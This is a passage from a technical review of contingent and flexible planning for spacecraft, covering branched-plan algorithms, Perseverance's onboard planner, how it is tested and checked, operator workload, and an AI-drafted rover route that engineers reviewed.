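Their method assumes that the spacecraft can't use any observation unless it spends a branch on it. Until then it has only a belief, which is a probability for each situation it might be in. At every step, the plan can either act without looking or spend one branch to observe, and then continue differently for each possible result. Working backward from the end of the plan, the method picks whichever is worth more:

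Vₖ(b, t) = max { maxₐ [R(b, a) + Vₖ(bₐ, t + 1)], Σₒ P(o | b) × Vₖ₋₁(bₒ, t) }

Here Vₖ(b, t) is the best expected reward from time t onward, with belief b and k branches left. The first option takes the action a that maximizes the sum of immediate reward R and later value. The second averages over the possible observations o and uses one branch, leaving k − 1. When k is 0, only the first option is available.

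The solution for k branches builds on the solution for k − 1, so one calculation also gives the value for every smaller limit on the number of branches. A team could plot those values to see where adding more branches is no longer worthwhile.

The limit on branches can apply to each path through the plan or to the whole plan. If every branch has two outcomes, a plan with three branches on each path can contain seven in total (1 + 2 + 4). Meuleau and Smith tested the limit per path, which is simpler to compute, but the operators' work depends more on the total. Limiting the total is harder because the program must also work out how to divide the remaining branches among the outcomes. With eight possible observations and five branches, there are 330 ways to use the first branch. If each branch compares one reading with a threshold, as in VAMOS, there are only 35.

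### Two doors and a tiger

In one of their test problems, a standard puzzle, a person faces two doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a reward is behind the other. Opening the reward door earns 6 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 10. Listening loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's side correctly 85 percent of the time. After a door opens, the tiger moves to a random side, and the game continues until the steps run out.

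Suppose there are two steps. Without a branch, the person can't act on what they hear. Opening a door blindly is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 and listening is worth −1, so the best plan is to listen twice, for a total of −2. With one branch, the person can listen once and then open the door on the quieter side. This plan is worth −1 + 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 10 = 2.6, which is 4.6 points more than listening twice.

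The same rewards give the values for longer games.

| Steps | No branches | One branch per path | Two branches per path | Three branches per path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | −3 | 1.6 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | −6 | −1.4 | 3.2 | 7.8 |

In the three-step game, a second branch lets the person listen again before choosing a door, which adds only about a quarter of a point. In the four-step game, the second branch allows another informed choice of door after the tiger has moved, and it adds 4.6 points, as much as the first. Over six steps, each of the three branches adds 4.6. A plan therefore needs a branch for each independent decision, so a few branches are enough if it contains only a few such decisions.

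The table also understates the work of preparing a plan. In the four-step game, a plan with two branches per path has three in total, because the person needs a second branch after opening the left door and another after opening the right one. If the whole plan may contain only two branches, its value falls from 5.2 to 2.9. The two later branches are identical, but paths in these plans never rejoin, so the plan must include the same steps twice.

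These are toy problems. The tiger game has two situations, and the other main test is a maze with 11 squares. On a 10-by-10 grid, the method was slower than simply listing the possible plans. *Incremental Contingency Planning* (Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues, 2003) describes a typical daily rover plan as having about a hundred activities, with time and energy that vary continuously. A problem like that is far beyond what an exact search can handle.

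### Adding a branch where the plan is likely to fail

The practical alternative is to start from one good plan and add branches one at a time. Drummond, Bresina and Swanson developed this method for an unattended telescope in Arizona (*Just-In-Case Scheduling*, 1994). The telescope has to center each star before measuring it, and the time this takes depends on the sky and on how accurately the telescope was pointing. Small delays add up until an observation misses its permitted start time and the schedule breaks.

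Just-in-Case Scheduling uses the hour before dusk to prepare for the most likely breaks in a telescope's schedule. The telescope could instead make a new schedule after each break, but it can't observe while it does so. Planners could also allow for the longest possible delays, but the telescope would then often stand idle.

Suppose an observation starts at 21:00 and takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The program treats the observation as equally likely to end at any time between 21:25 and 21:35. If the next observation has to start by 21:32, the last three of those ten minutes are too late, so the chance of missing it is 30 percent. The program multiplies this by the chance that the telescope gets that far in the schedule. If that chance is 50 percent, the probability of a break at this point is 15 percent.

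After finding the most likely break, the program uses an ordinary scheduler to produce an alternative schedule for the rest of the night from that point. It adds the result as a branch, then searches the enlarged schedule, including the new branch, for the most likely break.

Drummond and colleagues tested this on a schedule of 116 observations, simulating 1,000 nights for each number of branches with durations measured at the telescope. Without branches, the schedule had a 40 percent chance of breaking 14 percent of the way through the night and a 40 percent chance of running to the end. On average, it therefore lasted at most about two-thirds of the night. The first branch removed the early break but introduced a new one at 25 percent of the night. With ten branches, the schedule ran for an average of 96 percent of the night.

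This is the best evidence that a few branches can help a lot, but it measures how long a schedule lasts, and the gain in observing time was smaller. When a telescope's schedule breaks, the scheduler can make a new one, so the telescope loses only the time that rescheduling takes. The scheduler also needed only about a minute per branch, so it had time to prepare about fifty before dusk. A rover team that has to check every branch could not prepare nearly as many.

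The durations were also unusually predictable, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percent of the mean. When the team increased the variation in simulation, the schedules broke earlier, and each doubling of the number of branches helped less than the one before. The time needed to drive over unfamiliar ground is probably much harder to predict than the time needed to center a star.

### Adding a branch where it gains the most

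The point where a rover's plan is most likely to fail can be a poor place for a branch. Dearden and colleagues describe a rover that has 20 units of energy and must complete two activities to reach its goal, each using between 5 and 15 units. The rover is most likely to run out of energy during the second activity, but by then it has none left for an alternative. A branch is more useful after the first activity, while the rover can still do something else.

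They choose branch points by the expected gain in reward:

gain = ∫ P(r) × max {0, V_branch(r) − V_main(r)} dr

Here r is the energy left at the branch point, P(r) is how likely that amount is, and the two V terms are the values of switching to the branch and of continuing. The rover switches only when the branch is worth more.

Suppose that each activity is equally likely to use any amount of energy between 5 and 15 units, and that the team can offer a smaller observation that needs 5 units and is worth 30 points. After the first activity, the rover has between 5 and 15 units left. If it has 8, the second activity has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, so continuing is worth 30 points, the same as the smaller observation. If it has less than 8, the rover should switch to the smaller observation. This happens in 30 percent of cases and gains 15 points on average, so the branch adds 4.5 points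 to a plan worth 50. Placing the same observation after the second activity would add nothing in the cases where the rover has run out of energy.

Finding a branch's value requires planning the branch, and doing that for every possible branch point would take too long, so the program makes a rough estimate. It works backward from each goal and records how much energy the rover would need to reach it. In one example, a goal worth 5 points requires at least 25 units of energy at the start, while a goal worth 1 point requires 6. A branch for a rover with 10 units should therefore aim for the 1-point goal.

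The estimate uses average consumption and ignores some conflicts between activities. The program also adds whichever branch looks best at each step without revising earlier choices, so it may miss a better combination. Dearden and colleagues explain where to put branches, but they were still building the system and report no tests, so they offer no evidence about how many a rover needs.

Planners still use this approach. *SHERPA* (Balaban, Booth and colleagues, 2025) describes a ground tool for VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. The tool finds a baseline plan for the whole mission, lists the points where the mission is most at risk, and adds a contingency plan for each. Operators can change the conditions for leaving the baseline, and simulations then test the plan with slow drives, lost communications and other problems. People on Earth will drive VIPER,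 so the contingency plans prepare them for decisions they will make themselves. Balaban and colleagues say the tool greatly reduced the planners' work, but they don't report how many contingency plans a mission plan contained or how much each one improved it.

### A library of plans for use at any time

Some problems can happen at almost any point in a plan. If a plan has 20 steps and a wheel could fail during any of them, it needs 20 copies of the same branch. *Increased Flexibility and Robustness of Mars Rovers*, by Bresina, Golden and colleagues, describes the Contingent Rover Language, which avoids this duplication. A plan in this language has a main sequence with branches at particular points, and can also include a library of alternate plans that aren't tied to any point. The ground team writes the response to a wheel failure once and states when it applies.

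The rover can check those conditions after a failure, after each step or at regular intervals. If an alternate plan applies, the rover can run it and then return to the main plan, or abandon the rest of the main plan. It compares the expected reward of each option, including continuing the main plan.

In *Robustness via run-time adaptation of contingent plans*, Bresina and Washington describe a rover that has to find out what a rock is made of. Its best instrument is a spectrometer on the arm, but the rover may fail to reach the rock or to place the arm properly. The library could include alternatives for these cases, such as another attempt, a reading from the spectrometer on the mast, or just a photograph. A single plan covering every combination of failures would be too large to build, check and send.

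A library means less writing for the operators, but it makes approval harder. People can check each alternate plan on its own, but with five alternate plans and 20 steps where the rover might insert one, there are 100 possible insertions. Bresina and Washington therefore want the rover to check the merged plan against safety rules from the ground and remove steps that conflict. The operators would then have to trust the software that does this as well as the plans. Rovers ran branched plans in field tests in 1999 and 2000, but neither test used the library.

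In a 1999 test of the Marsokhod rover in the Mojave Desert, the team prepared branches for several problems. If the rover lost track of its target, it took a mosaic of images so the team could work out where it was. If a wheel failed or the rover tilted too far, it photographed its wheels. These branches did little to complete the original plan, but they gave the team the information it needed to write the next one.

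The ground software could also add branches automatically, using an extended version of Just-in-Case Scheduling. The team made little use of this because the scientists supplied a fixed list of tasks, which left the software with nothing to put in a branch. The software also prepared only for shortages of time, energy and memory. Bresina and colleagues found that most failures had other causes, such as lost targets and unusual motor currents, so more branches of the same kind would not have helped in those cases.

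*Mission planning and target tracking for autonomous instrument placement* describes a planner for another NASA test rover, K9, that did prepare for lost targets. It generated a large set of alternate plans to cover tracking failures and uncertain resource use. The complete system could place instruments on several rocks within 10 meters of the rover.

### When a few branches are enough

Drummond and colleagues conclude that a few branches work well under three conditions. The original plan must have a substantial chance of failing, a few possible failures must account for most of that chance, and the replacement plans must be no harder to protect than the original.

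Their telescope met all three conditions. The six-step tiger game doesn't meet the second, because its value is spread evenly over three decisions. In the Mojave test, a few kinds of failure may well have caused most of the trouble, but the software had no model of them. A team therefore needs a record of past failures before it can tell whether ten branches will cover most failures or hardly any.

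Perseverance's optional activities don't meet the first condition. Nearly all of them run, so a branch that replaced one when it didn't fit would rarely be used. An optional activity or a VAMOS extension can also be used in many situations, so the spacecraft can behave in many more ways than people have written out.

None of the methods for adding branches accounts for the operators' time. They stop when they reach a fixed number of branches, when the plan seems safe enough, or when time runs out. Horstmann and Zilberstein come closer by letting the team give up a chosen share of the reward for a simpler plan. They measure a plan's complexity by multiplying together its number of steps, the average number of exits per step, and the average number of conditions per exit.

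In their example, a rover has 240 seconds to collect data at two sites and return to its starting point. The best policy is a table of about 1,500 entries, but their program turned it into a plan with six steps. The rover drives to the richer site and collects data until less than 128 seconds remain. It then collects data at the other site until less than 57 seconds remain, and drives back. The complexity score fell from 10,122 to 11. The short plan depends on repeating a step until a time limit, which ordinary branched plans don't allow. Meuleau and Smith note that NASA required rover plans without loops, and the Contingent Rover Language allows loops only inside individual commands.

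A team may also accept a large table if software can check it. Balaban and colleagues are developing tables that give the best action for every modeled state of a single spacecraft system. The spacecraft can look up its response almost instantly, and engineers can test the table before launch. Their first case is the life-detection instruments on Enceladus Orbilander, a proposed mission to a moon of Saturn. *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* (2025) describes the method, which computes in advance which instrument to use next, given the uncertain results so far. In tests, the policy was more accurate than the mission's baseline procedure and made better use of its samples. The plan has no limit on branches, which is practical because it covers one group of instruments instead of a whole day's work. Nobody would approve the entries one at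 a time, so the plan's safety depends on the tests and on the model used to compute the table.

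## Checking the options before uplink, and the operators' work

A team on Earth can't check every way a sol could go under a flexible plan. Eight optional activities give 2⁸ = 256 subsets, because each activity either runs or doesn't. Two switch groups of three versions each multiply that by nine, to 2,304. If order also counts, the rover could run none, some or all of the eight optional activities in 109,601 sequences, even ignoring start times and the versions in the switch groups.

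When operators approve each activity, they haven't approved every combination. A team can review the rules that keep two activities apart or in order, since eight activities form only 28 pairs, but these rules can't stop several activities from together exceeding a shared limit. If the battery has 25 percentage points of charge to spare and each optional activity uses 10, any two will fit but three won't. Perseverance's planner calculates these totals on board, so operators who approve a plan are also relying on the planner to add up time and energy correctly.

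Most combinations of optional activities are rare. On Perseverance, about 96 percent of optional activities run. If each of eight activities independently had a 96 percent chance of running, all eight would run 72 percent of the time and exactly seven another 24 percent, so nine of the 256 possible subsets would cover 96 percent of cases. But a cold morning or a low battery can stop several activities at once, and a team that checks only the common subsets will miss the ones that occur on those sols.

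Perseverance's real plans contain fewer choices than this. The mission never enabled switch groups, and the published figures imply about 1.4 optional activities per sol, or about four in a three-sol plan, which gives 16 subsets. Start times vary much more, and they can matter just as much, because commands that work well from one start time can stall from another. In June 2025, the rover drove a record 411.7 meters in one sol. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rover had to take a bearing from the Sun partway through the drive. The team made sure this happened long enough after noon that the rover wouldn't have to stop and wait for the Sun to sink.

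### Testing the planner once

The team tested the planner itself at length, mostly before the first use, and gives each new plan a much shorter check. Testing began in October 2021, and the testers could eventually draw on about 500 sols of work with fixed sequences.

The team first tested single capabilities, such as starting a plan, handing over to the next plan, heating, waking up and working alongside the rover's fault protection. They used four test systems, which Reich and Chien rank by how much of the real rover each contains.

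| Test system | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Trying out test cases quickly |
| Workstation Test Set | All the flight software | Most of the official tests |
| Mission System Testbed | The flight software and flight computer | Timing, and heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Driving, imaging and other complete activities |

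The Workstation Test Set runs up to eight times faster than real time, so simulating a sol takes about three hours. At that speed, one workstation would need nearly 300 days to simulate all 2,304 combinations once. The team could run several copies in parallel, but each combination would still need many runs with different temperatures and durations. The team kept the work manageable by testing capabilities one at a time.

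One set of tests covered the rules that make an activity depend on an earlier one. Parjan and Gaines describe a chain of four activities, A to D, in which B runs too long for C to start. If D requires C to have finished, the rover drops D as well. If D requires C either to have finished or not to be in the schedule, D still runs. Both rules keep the activities in order when they run on time, but with the first, a single overrun can cancel all the remaining activities that sol. The software behaved as intended in both cases, so the danger is that an operator will choose the wrong rule.

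Some of the planner's rules are hard to guess. For example, if a condition refers to an activity that isn't in the current plan or the last two, the planner treats the condition as false, even if it only requires that the activity *not* be scheduled. The requirements therefore called for ground software that offers operators simple choices and builds the detailed conditions itself.

The testers then took plans that the rover had carried out between sols 100 and 600, converted them to the new format and ran them with the planner in control. The plans included drives, sampling and work with the arm. The team dropped a planned series of formal Monte Carlo tests, which would have simulated many sols with randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien say that real plans and flight data replaced these tests, but that the tests would have been critical if the rover had used its planner from landing.

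Random variation was central to the tests of Earth Observing-1. Reich and Chien argue that randomly varied scenarios weren't enough for Perseverance, because the rover is more complicated and Mars is less predictable than an orbit. That is a good reason to test each capability separately, but a weaker reason to leave out random tests. The people who wrote the old plans fixed every start time and included no optional activities, so random tests would probably have been better at finding problems in combinations no one had thought of.

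By February 2025, the team had run 182 test cases and opened 59 problem reports. Six more problems had appeared in flight. Several of the most serious ones involved heating. The engineers fixed some problems in the software and dealt with others by adding a rule for operators to follow. Adding a rule is quicker, but operators then have to check every plan against it.

The designers had put off the hopper, a waiting list for activities, until the second release. System tests on the Earth-based rover showed that plans for several sols needed more activities than expected, so the team moved the hopper into the first release and tested it too. Together, the hopper and the set of activities under consideration can hold 100 activities.

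Perseverance first ran the planner in three trials between May and July 2023. The first lasted about half an hour and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added radio passes, sleep and heating, and the third covered a whole sol of real work. In August, the operations team rehearsed with the Earth-based rover for almost two weeks, using the results of one simulated sol to plan the next. The team fully met every listed objective except heating that continues from one plan into the next, which it met in part.

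### Checking each plan

*Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools the team uses to check a plan before uplink. Operators enter the activities and their constraints, and Copilot works out a likely schedule. If an activity doesn't fit, Crosscheck shows each scheduling step and explains why, so the operators can widen a time window or drop an activity before the rover has to drop one. The science and engineering teams write the command sequences. Then a simulator called SSim, which contains real modules of the rover's flight software, reads the finished plan file, builds a schedule from the latest telemetry and simulates the rover carrying it out.

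The team simulates only the most likely course of the sol, though it first intended to simulate every possible one. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is generally enough because ordinary limits on the rover rule out most of the alternatives. For example, the cameras mostly work in daylight. Three instruments share the mast, so they share its heating. Three others share the turret at the end of the arm, and the rover can't use the mast while it is placing one of them on a rock.

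Limits on the order of activities can greatly reduce the number of possible sequences. Eight unconstrained activities can run in 40,320 orders. If they form two chains of four, each with a fixed order, only 70 orders remain. If the second chain must also wait for the first to finish, only one order remains.

In the first release, the ground software enforced the fixed order by adding constraints to every plan. It also reduced overlaps and limited how far start times could move. Connell and colleagues thought the extra development work was worthwhile because operators could get used to the planner while testers still worked on the harder cases.

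SSim is least reliable when conditions on Mars are hard to predict. It has to use predicted temperatures and battery charge, and because its activities don't last exactly as long as the real ones, it also reschedules at different moments from the rover. A successful run shows that the plan works if the predictions are about right, but not what happens if the arm takes an extra half hour to warm up. For that, the team relies on the constraints in the plan, other flight software that can reject the planner's requests, and the rover's fault protection.

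Operators now do some of the checking on the following shift. Under the old system, the plan was a good enough record of what the rover had done. Now the real times can differ a lot from the predicted ones, so a program called AutoRML rewrites the plan to match the telemetry. Operators use this version to see what happened, and SSim can use it as the starting point for the next simulation. If a choice is puzzling, engineers can rerun the planner's code on Earth from the same initial conditions and trace how it chose step by step, which was never necessary with the old fixed sequences.

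### Why a sol can't end in two different ways

The team never lets the rover choose between a driving sol and a drilling sol because, according to Hazelrig and colleagues, time for planning and writing sequences is limited. Each kind of sol would need its own commands, and the rover would use only one set.

Later plans would also take more work. After a drive, the team needs images of the new place before it can choose rocks to study, whereas after drilling, the rover is still in the old place with a core to deal with. On a restricted sol, the team has to write the next plan before it learns which of the two happened, so it would need two versions. In a three-sol plan where each sol could end in two ways, the team would have to prepare seven sols' worth of commands: one version of the first sol, two of the second and four of the third.

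Filming dust devils or measuring the weather doesn't move the rover, so the next plan works whether or not the optional activity ran. Such activities therefore take much less work to offer than a choice between two main tasks. Longer drives fall in between. The rover may stop tens of meters beyond the predicted spot, but the team already expected to see new ground. The rover drove 70 meters farther than predicted on its way to park for the solar conjunction of late 2023, when the Sun blocked radio contact with Mars. According to Parjan and Gaines, this freed a whole sol for other work.

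The rule against two endings makes the rover somewhat less adaptable. If a drive fails in its first minutes, the rover can't fall back on drilling, even if it has a full battery and an interesting rock within reach. It can only run whatever smaller activities the team included.

### What went wrong on Mars

The mission files a report whenever something surprising happens. From October 2023 to March 2025, it filed 159, and Waldram connects 25 of them (about 16 percent) with the planner and its ground tools. He counted broadly, including anything new compared with the old way of working. Far more of the 25 concerned problems the team caught on the ground, some with SSim, than problems on the rover.

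Six of the reports dealt with activities that failed. Waldram attributes them as follows:

- **Heating tables, 3.5.** The planner relies on tables of predicted heating times. The team makes them with new scripts, and people still have to review the results by hand, which leaves room for mistakes.
- **The planner's software, 1.5.** In one case an activity failed to get a place in the schedule, and the software was only part of the cause. In the other, the team activated a plan in an unusual way, which exposed a flaw that made the rover reject the plan file.
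- **The process around a ground tool, 1.**

A heating error usually shows up as a missing activity. Suppose an observation must start by 10:30 and the table lists a 50-minute warm-up for the instrument, though 30 minutes would be enough. If the rover can't begin heating before 9:50, the planner calculates a start at 10:40 and drops the observation, which could have begun at 10:20. Hazelrig and colleagues call these nuisance drops. The planner also contains several workarounds for older heating software and hardware. These use up margin that operators can't see, and Hazelrig and colleagues write that the rover occasionally seems to disobey the laws of physics.

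At first, operators could avoid the drops only by adjusting plans by hand, which was tedious and hard to teach. The ground tool automated much of this work by adding a helper activity before an inflexible observation, though this used some energy.

When the power models don't match, the planning model usually predicts too little charge, so the team plans less mandatory work than the rover could do. In the first months, the rover had to discard about 20 percent of the energy it saved because its battery was already full. Predicting too much charge would be worse, because operators would approve mandatory work that the rover then had to drop. The published accounts mostly describe predictions that were too low.

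Another cause on Waldram's list comes closest to the problem of unchecked combinations. In some cases, the ground model contained wrong information about which activities could run at the same time. A reviewer who checks activities one by one can miss this mistake because each activity is correct on its own.

Six reports of failed activities in about 257 plans is one for every 43 plans, which seems low for a new system. But operators may not have filed a report for every nuisance drop, and nobody has published a matching count for the sols before the planner took over, so it's unclear whether plans now fail more or less often. The failures were tolerable, since none of the 25 problems made the team go back to fixed sequences. In September 2025, Chien reported that the team had gone back to them only for solar conjunction, though Hazelrig and colleagues also mention software updates and recovery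 from safe mode. The mission rated the planner at its highest level of open risk when it entered service, but by March 2025 it rated the planner and the old method the same.

### Stating the constraints in advance

Under fixed sequences, a scientist who wanted a picture at noon had it scheduled for noon. With the planner, somebody has to specify how early or late the picture would still be useful and every other condition it depends on. Hazelrig and colleagues found that people usually knew all this already, and that the difficulty was getting them to say it at the start. Some teams also had to rewrite sequences that assumed a particular clock time.

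The mission began planning this way on 25 August 2023, about six weeks before the onboard planner took control. Constraints help a ground scheduler too, so the effort of writing them isn't due only to autonomy. Several of the tools aren't specific to autonomy either. Copilot and SSim had been in use since landing, when the rover still ran fixed sequences. The planner did require new programs to show the onboard schedule and reconstruct what happened.

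Perseverance's ground system was built with the planner in mind, which kept later changes small. Switching to the planner changed one of the 50 agreements on what each team delivers to the others and added two, both for heating tables. This approach took more work earlier, because the engineers started largely from scratch instead of adapting Curiosity's tools. Four months before landing, they still needed about two hours to bundle a set of commands for uplink. They put off other improvements, often for years.

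Waldram notes that if the planner couldn't handle some ordinary task, the team would have had to keep the old system running beside it, with two sets of procedures and a greater risk of sending the wrong commands. Before the switch, a working group therefore listed everything the old system could do and found a way to do each thing with the planner. Some tasks fitted the planner badly. For example, a heater switch on the arm that handles samples disturbs the arm's force readings, so the team has to keep the rover awake across several activities when the planner would normally let it sleep.

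### Training, a temporary specialist and shorter shifts

Over 150 people took part in the training, which had seven sessions and more than ten hours of material. If everyone attended every session, they spent at least 1,500 hours in total, a little less than one person's working year. The mission also held weekly meetings with the instrument teams for several months, seven tabletop planning exercises, and the August rehearsal, which required operators to work on days off. Connell and colleagues say that winning agreement and trust was often harder than writing the software.

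For about the first six months, each shift had a specialist called the OBP (Onboard Planner) Chair. This person explained the planner's behavior to the others, checked the new command files and reconstructed what the rover had done. The mission then ended the role and gave its duties to existing engineers. By then, more people knew how to do the work.

Shift length is the best available measure of the operators' daily workload. The 2018 plan for Perseverance called for a five-hour planning shift from the day of landing. Earlier rovers had begun with two teams working a combined 16 hours, and Curiosity was down to one team working seven hours by 2020. In March 2025 talks, Waldram reported an average of 6.5 hours for Perseverance, while Hazelrig and colleagues reported an average of less than six for single-sol plans, an hour shorter than when the planner entered service.

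The averages of 5.9 and 6.5 hours can both be right, because plans for several sols take longer. The 257 plans that Waldram counts covered 429 sols. If every plan had covered either one sol or three, about a third would have been three-sol plans. If single-sol plans averaged 5.9 hours, the three-sol plans would need to average about 7.7 hours for the overall average to be 6.5. Both the single-sol and overall averages exceed the five-hour goal.

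The mission team had feared that the planner would make shifts unmanageable. The extra hour saved since the switch suggests that it didn't, but doesn't prove that the planner reduces work, because operators also gained practice in that time and the software teams kept making the ground tools faster. Before the switch, the team had agreed to reconsider using the planner if several single-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours, though it was ready to accept ten hours on the first day. Planning times never forced the team to abandon the planner.

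None of these averages gives the number of people on a shift. Maimone and colleagues say that the team responsible for driving, arm operations and sampling has had up to 60 engineers and has gone through several rounds of layoffs. Most of the team's work would be necessary with any kind of planner, since somebody has to write the drive and arm commands.

### How much of the work comes from the alternatives

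The first release offered the rover no optional activities, yet it already required the training, the specialist, the heating tables and most of the new tools. The mission needed these because it let start times and heating vary, and it would have needed them even if it had never given the rover a list of alternatives.

The two published lists of tests evidently don't count the same things, so they don't reliably show how much extra testing the second release needed for optional activities and reordering. Parjan and Gaines list 32 sets of tests, 57 problems and 154 requirements for the first release. A year later, Reich and Chien list 35 sets of tests and 59 problems, but only 139 requirements.

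The operators' daily work is easier to estimate. Chien's figures imply that for every 100 activities the rover must run, the team offers about eight optional ones, and all but about 0.3 of them run. If an optional activity takes as much effort as any other, the list adds around 8 percent to the work of writing and checking sequences. Almost none of that work is wasted, whereas a switch group of three versions would leave two of its three sequences unused every time. The increase may be smaller than 8 percent, because many of the optional activities are weather observations repeated at the same time each day.

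The alternatives on Perseverance add little to the operators' work, partly because there are few of them and partly because they nearly always run. If the list were longer, more of the activities wouldn't fit, and the team would waste more of its preparation. If the team offered 30 optional activities per 100 and only half ran, it would write two sequences for each one that ran.

Benefits are easier to find for the whole planner than for its alternatives alone. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the gain in science productivity at more than 10 percent. In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026), Chien, Francis and Gaines credit the planner with a significant cut in idle time. These gains should be weighed against all the work on training, testing and tools, of which the 8 percent of extra sequences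 is only one part.

### Drives planned with generative AI

Preparing options could take less work if software wrote the first draft. Something similar happened on 8 and 10 December 2025, when Perseverance followed routes planned by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. Human planners normally choose the waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions, and place them no more than about 100 meters apart. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the model identified boulders, sand ripples and other hazards in orbital images and slope data, then planned a path between the hazards and set its waypoints. The rover drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second.

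Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience collected over years of driving. The model built the route from ten-meter segments, revised its own draft and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language. The engineers then ran the result through their usual simulation, which covers more than 500,000 variables, and made only minor changes. For instance, the drivers adjusted the route at one narrow corridor because ground-level images showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly than the orbital images the model had used.

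The engineers estimate that this method will halve the time needed to plan a route, but that forecast comes from the company that makes the model. Neither account includes the hours spent on the two drives or on preparing the data beforehand. The drives do show that a model can draft a route good enough to send to Mars after light editing.

Driving is a favorable case because the rover can correct small mistakes in a route. Its navigation software looks for obstacles between waypoints and steers around them. According to the breakdown by Maimone and colleagues, Perseverance had covered about three-quarters of its total distance in this mode by December 2025. The arm has less room for error. Since the focus mechanism of the SHERLOC spectrometer failed in January 2024, the team has had to place the instrument within about half a millimeter of the right distance from the rock.

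The model also produced one route for each drive, so the onboard planner had no more options than before. Whether faster drafting would lead to more options depends on how the work divides between writing and checking. Suppose an activity takes 40 minutes to write and 20 to check. Halving the writing time cuts the total from 60 minutes to 40, so the team can prepare 50% more options in the same time. If writing takes 20 minutes and checking takes 40, halving the writing time cuts the total only to 50 minutes, which allows 20% more. No one has published this division for Perseverance. The December drives still went through simulation and human review, and every additional option would have to as well.

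## Measuring how much adaptivity is left

Preparing more options makes sense only if they recover a good share of what a freer planner could achieve. A simple fraction expresses that share:

retained adaptivity = (restricted planner − fixed sequence) / (freer planner − fixed sequence)

Each term is the total value of the work done, for example in points for completed observations. Suppose that in one week a fixed sequence earns 100 points, a planner limited to approved options earns 120, and a planner that creates its own activities earns 150. The restricted planner has gained 20 of a possible 50 points, or 40 percent. The result can be negative if the restricted planner does worse than the fixed sequence, for instance by dropping mandatory work. The result is also unreliable when the freer planner gains very little over the fixed sequence, because a small error in any term changes the fraction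 a lot.

### What flight records leave out

The three values have to come from the same days, with the same terrain, temperatures and faults. Perseverance's records cover thousands of activities under its onboard planner, but the rover didn't repeat those sols with fixed sequences, and no planner with more freedom has run a rover on Mars.

Engineers could reconstruct the fixed sequence fairly well. The rover logged how long each activity took, so they could replay those durations with the start times that the old rules would have set. They can't do the same for a freer planner, because it might have driven to a rock that nobody photographed. They would have to simulate the landscape, and the planner's score would depend on how many interesting rocks they put in the simulation.

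Someone also has to decide how many points a rock is worth compared with an hour of weather data. This choice tends to favor the freer planner, because such planners usually work by maximizing a score. If a study judges the planner by that same score, the planner will look good even if scientists would have preferred something else.

Simulations can supply all three terms, but few studies include all three kinds of planner. The switch group tests compared each method with an all-knowing scheduler, but that scheduler had to choose from the same versions of the activity. The tiger game comes closer. Over six steps, allowing one branch per path adds a third as much reward as allowing three.

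### Activities that end early

Choosing among approved options works best when an activity ends early, because the next one is often ready to start. How much time the spacecraft recovers depends on how quickly it reacts. Agrawal and colleagues simulated this in *Analyzing the effectiveness of rescheduling and Flexible Execution methods to address uncertainty*, using artificial plans and the best available models of Perseverance's sols. They compared a scheduler that runs at fixed intervals with one that runs when something changes, each with and without flexible execution, which shifts start times between runs. The scheduler on Mars resembles a hybrid of the two that Chi and colleagues had defined.

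The study separates the time lost waiting for a scheduling run to begin from the time lost during the run. Its ideal for comparison is a scheduler that takes no time. Suppose an activity ends ten minutes early and the next is allowed to start immediately. In the early design for Perseverance, the scheduler ran every six minutes and took up to three and a half. On average, the rover would wait three minutes for a run to begin and up to three and a half for the result, so it would recover about 35 percent of the ten minutes. A scheduler that began its run as soon as the activity ended would recover 65 percent. Flexible execution doesn't wait for a run, so it would recover nearly all ten minutes.

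The study's formula for lost time didn't quite match the simulated sols, which used realistic plans. Agrawal and colleagues traced the mismatch to three features of those plans by removing them and measuring the effect.

A freer planner would have little advantage here. It has the same ten minutes to fill, and it can do better than the restricted planner only if no approved activity fits. Operators can make that less likely by adding activities to the approved list.

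### A lander that can't recharge

Failures are harder to handle than early finishes. JPL has studied a lander that would look for signs of life on Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter. Its battery couldn't recharge, and it would be out of contact with Earth for more than 42 of every 84 hours. It would earn most of its points only when data reached Earth, so digging up and analyzing a sample would earn almost nothing if the lander never sent back the results.

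Wang, Russino and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Efficacy of Flexible Execution, Replanning, and Plan Optimization*, compared four ways of running the lander. A fuller account followed in 2024 from Russino, Wang and colleagues, in *Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander*. The four strategies are:

- **Static:** the lander follows a fixed plan and stops for good at the first failure.
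- **Ground:** the lander follows the same plan but waits for help from Earth after each failure, much as Mars rovers have done.
- **Flexible execution:** the lander can delay a task until conditions are right or retry one that failed, and it waits for Earth if neither works.
- **Replanning:** the lander tries flexible execution first, then searches for a new plan using its latest estimates of time, energy and the value of each target. It waits for Earth only if it finds no solution.

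Flexible execution can serve as a proxy for a tightly restricted planner, and replanning for a freer one. Even the lander that replans would build its plans from 15 basic tasks that people had written, such as digging at a site or sending data, though it would find the sampling targets in its own images. Perseverance's planner falls between the two. It rebuilds its schedule, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can't act on a discovery that makes a target more valuable.

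The papers give a formula for each strategy's expected value. In slightly simplified notation, the last three are:

ground = u × (b − F × n × g)

flexible execution = u × (b − (F − X) × n × g)

replanning = D + u × (b − n × (E × g + R × r))

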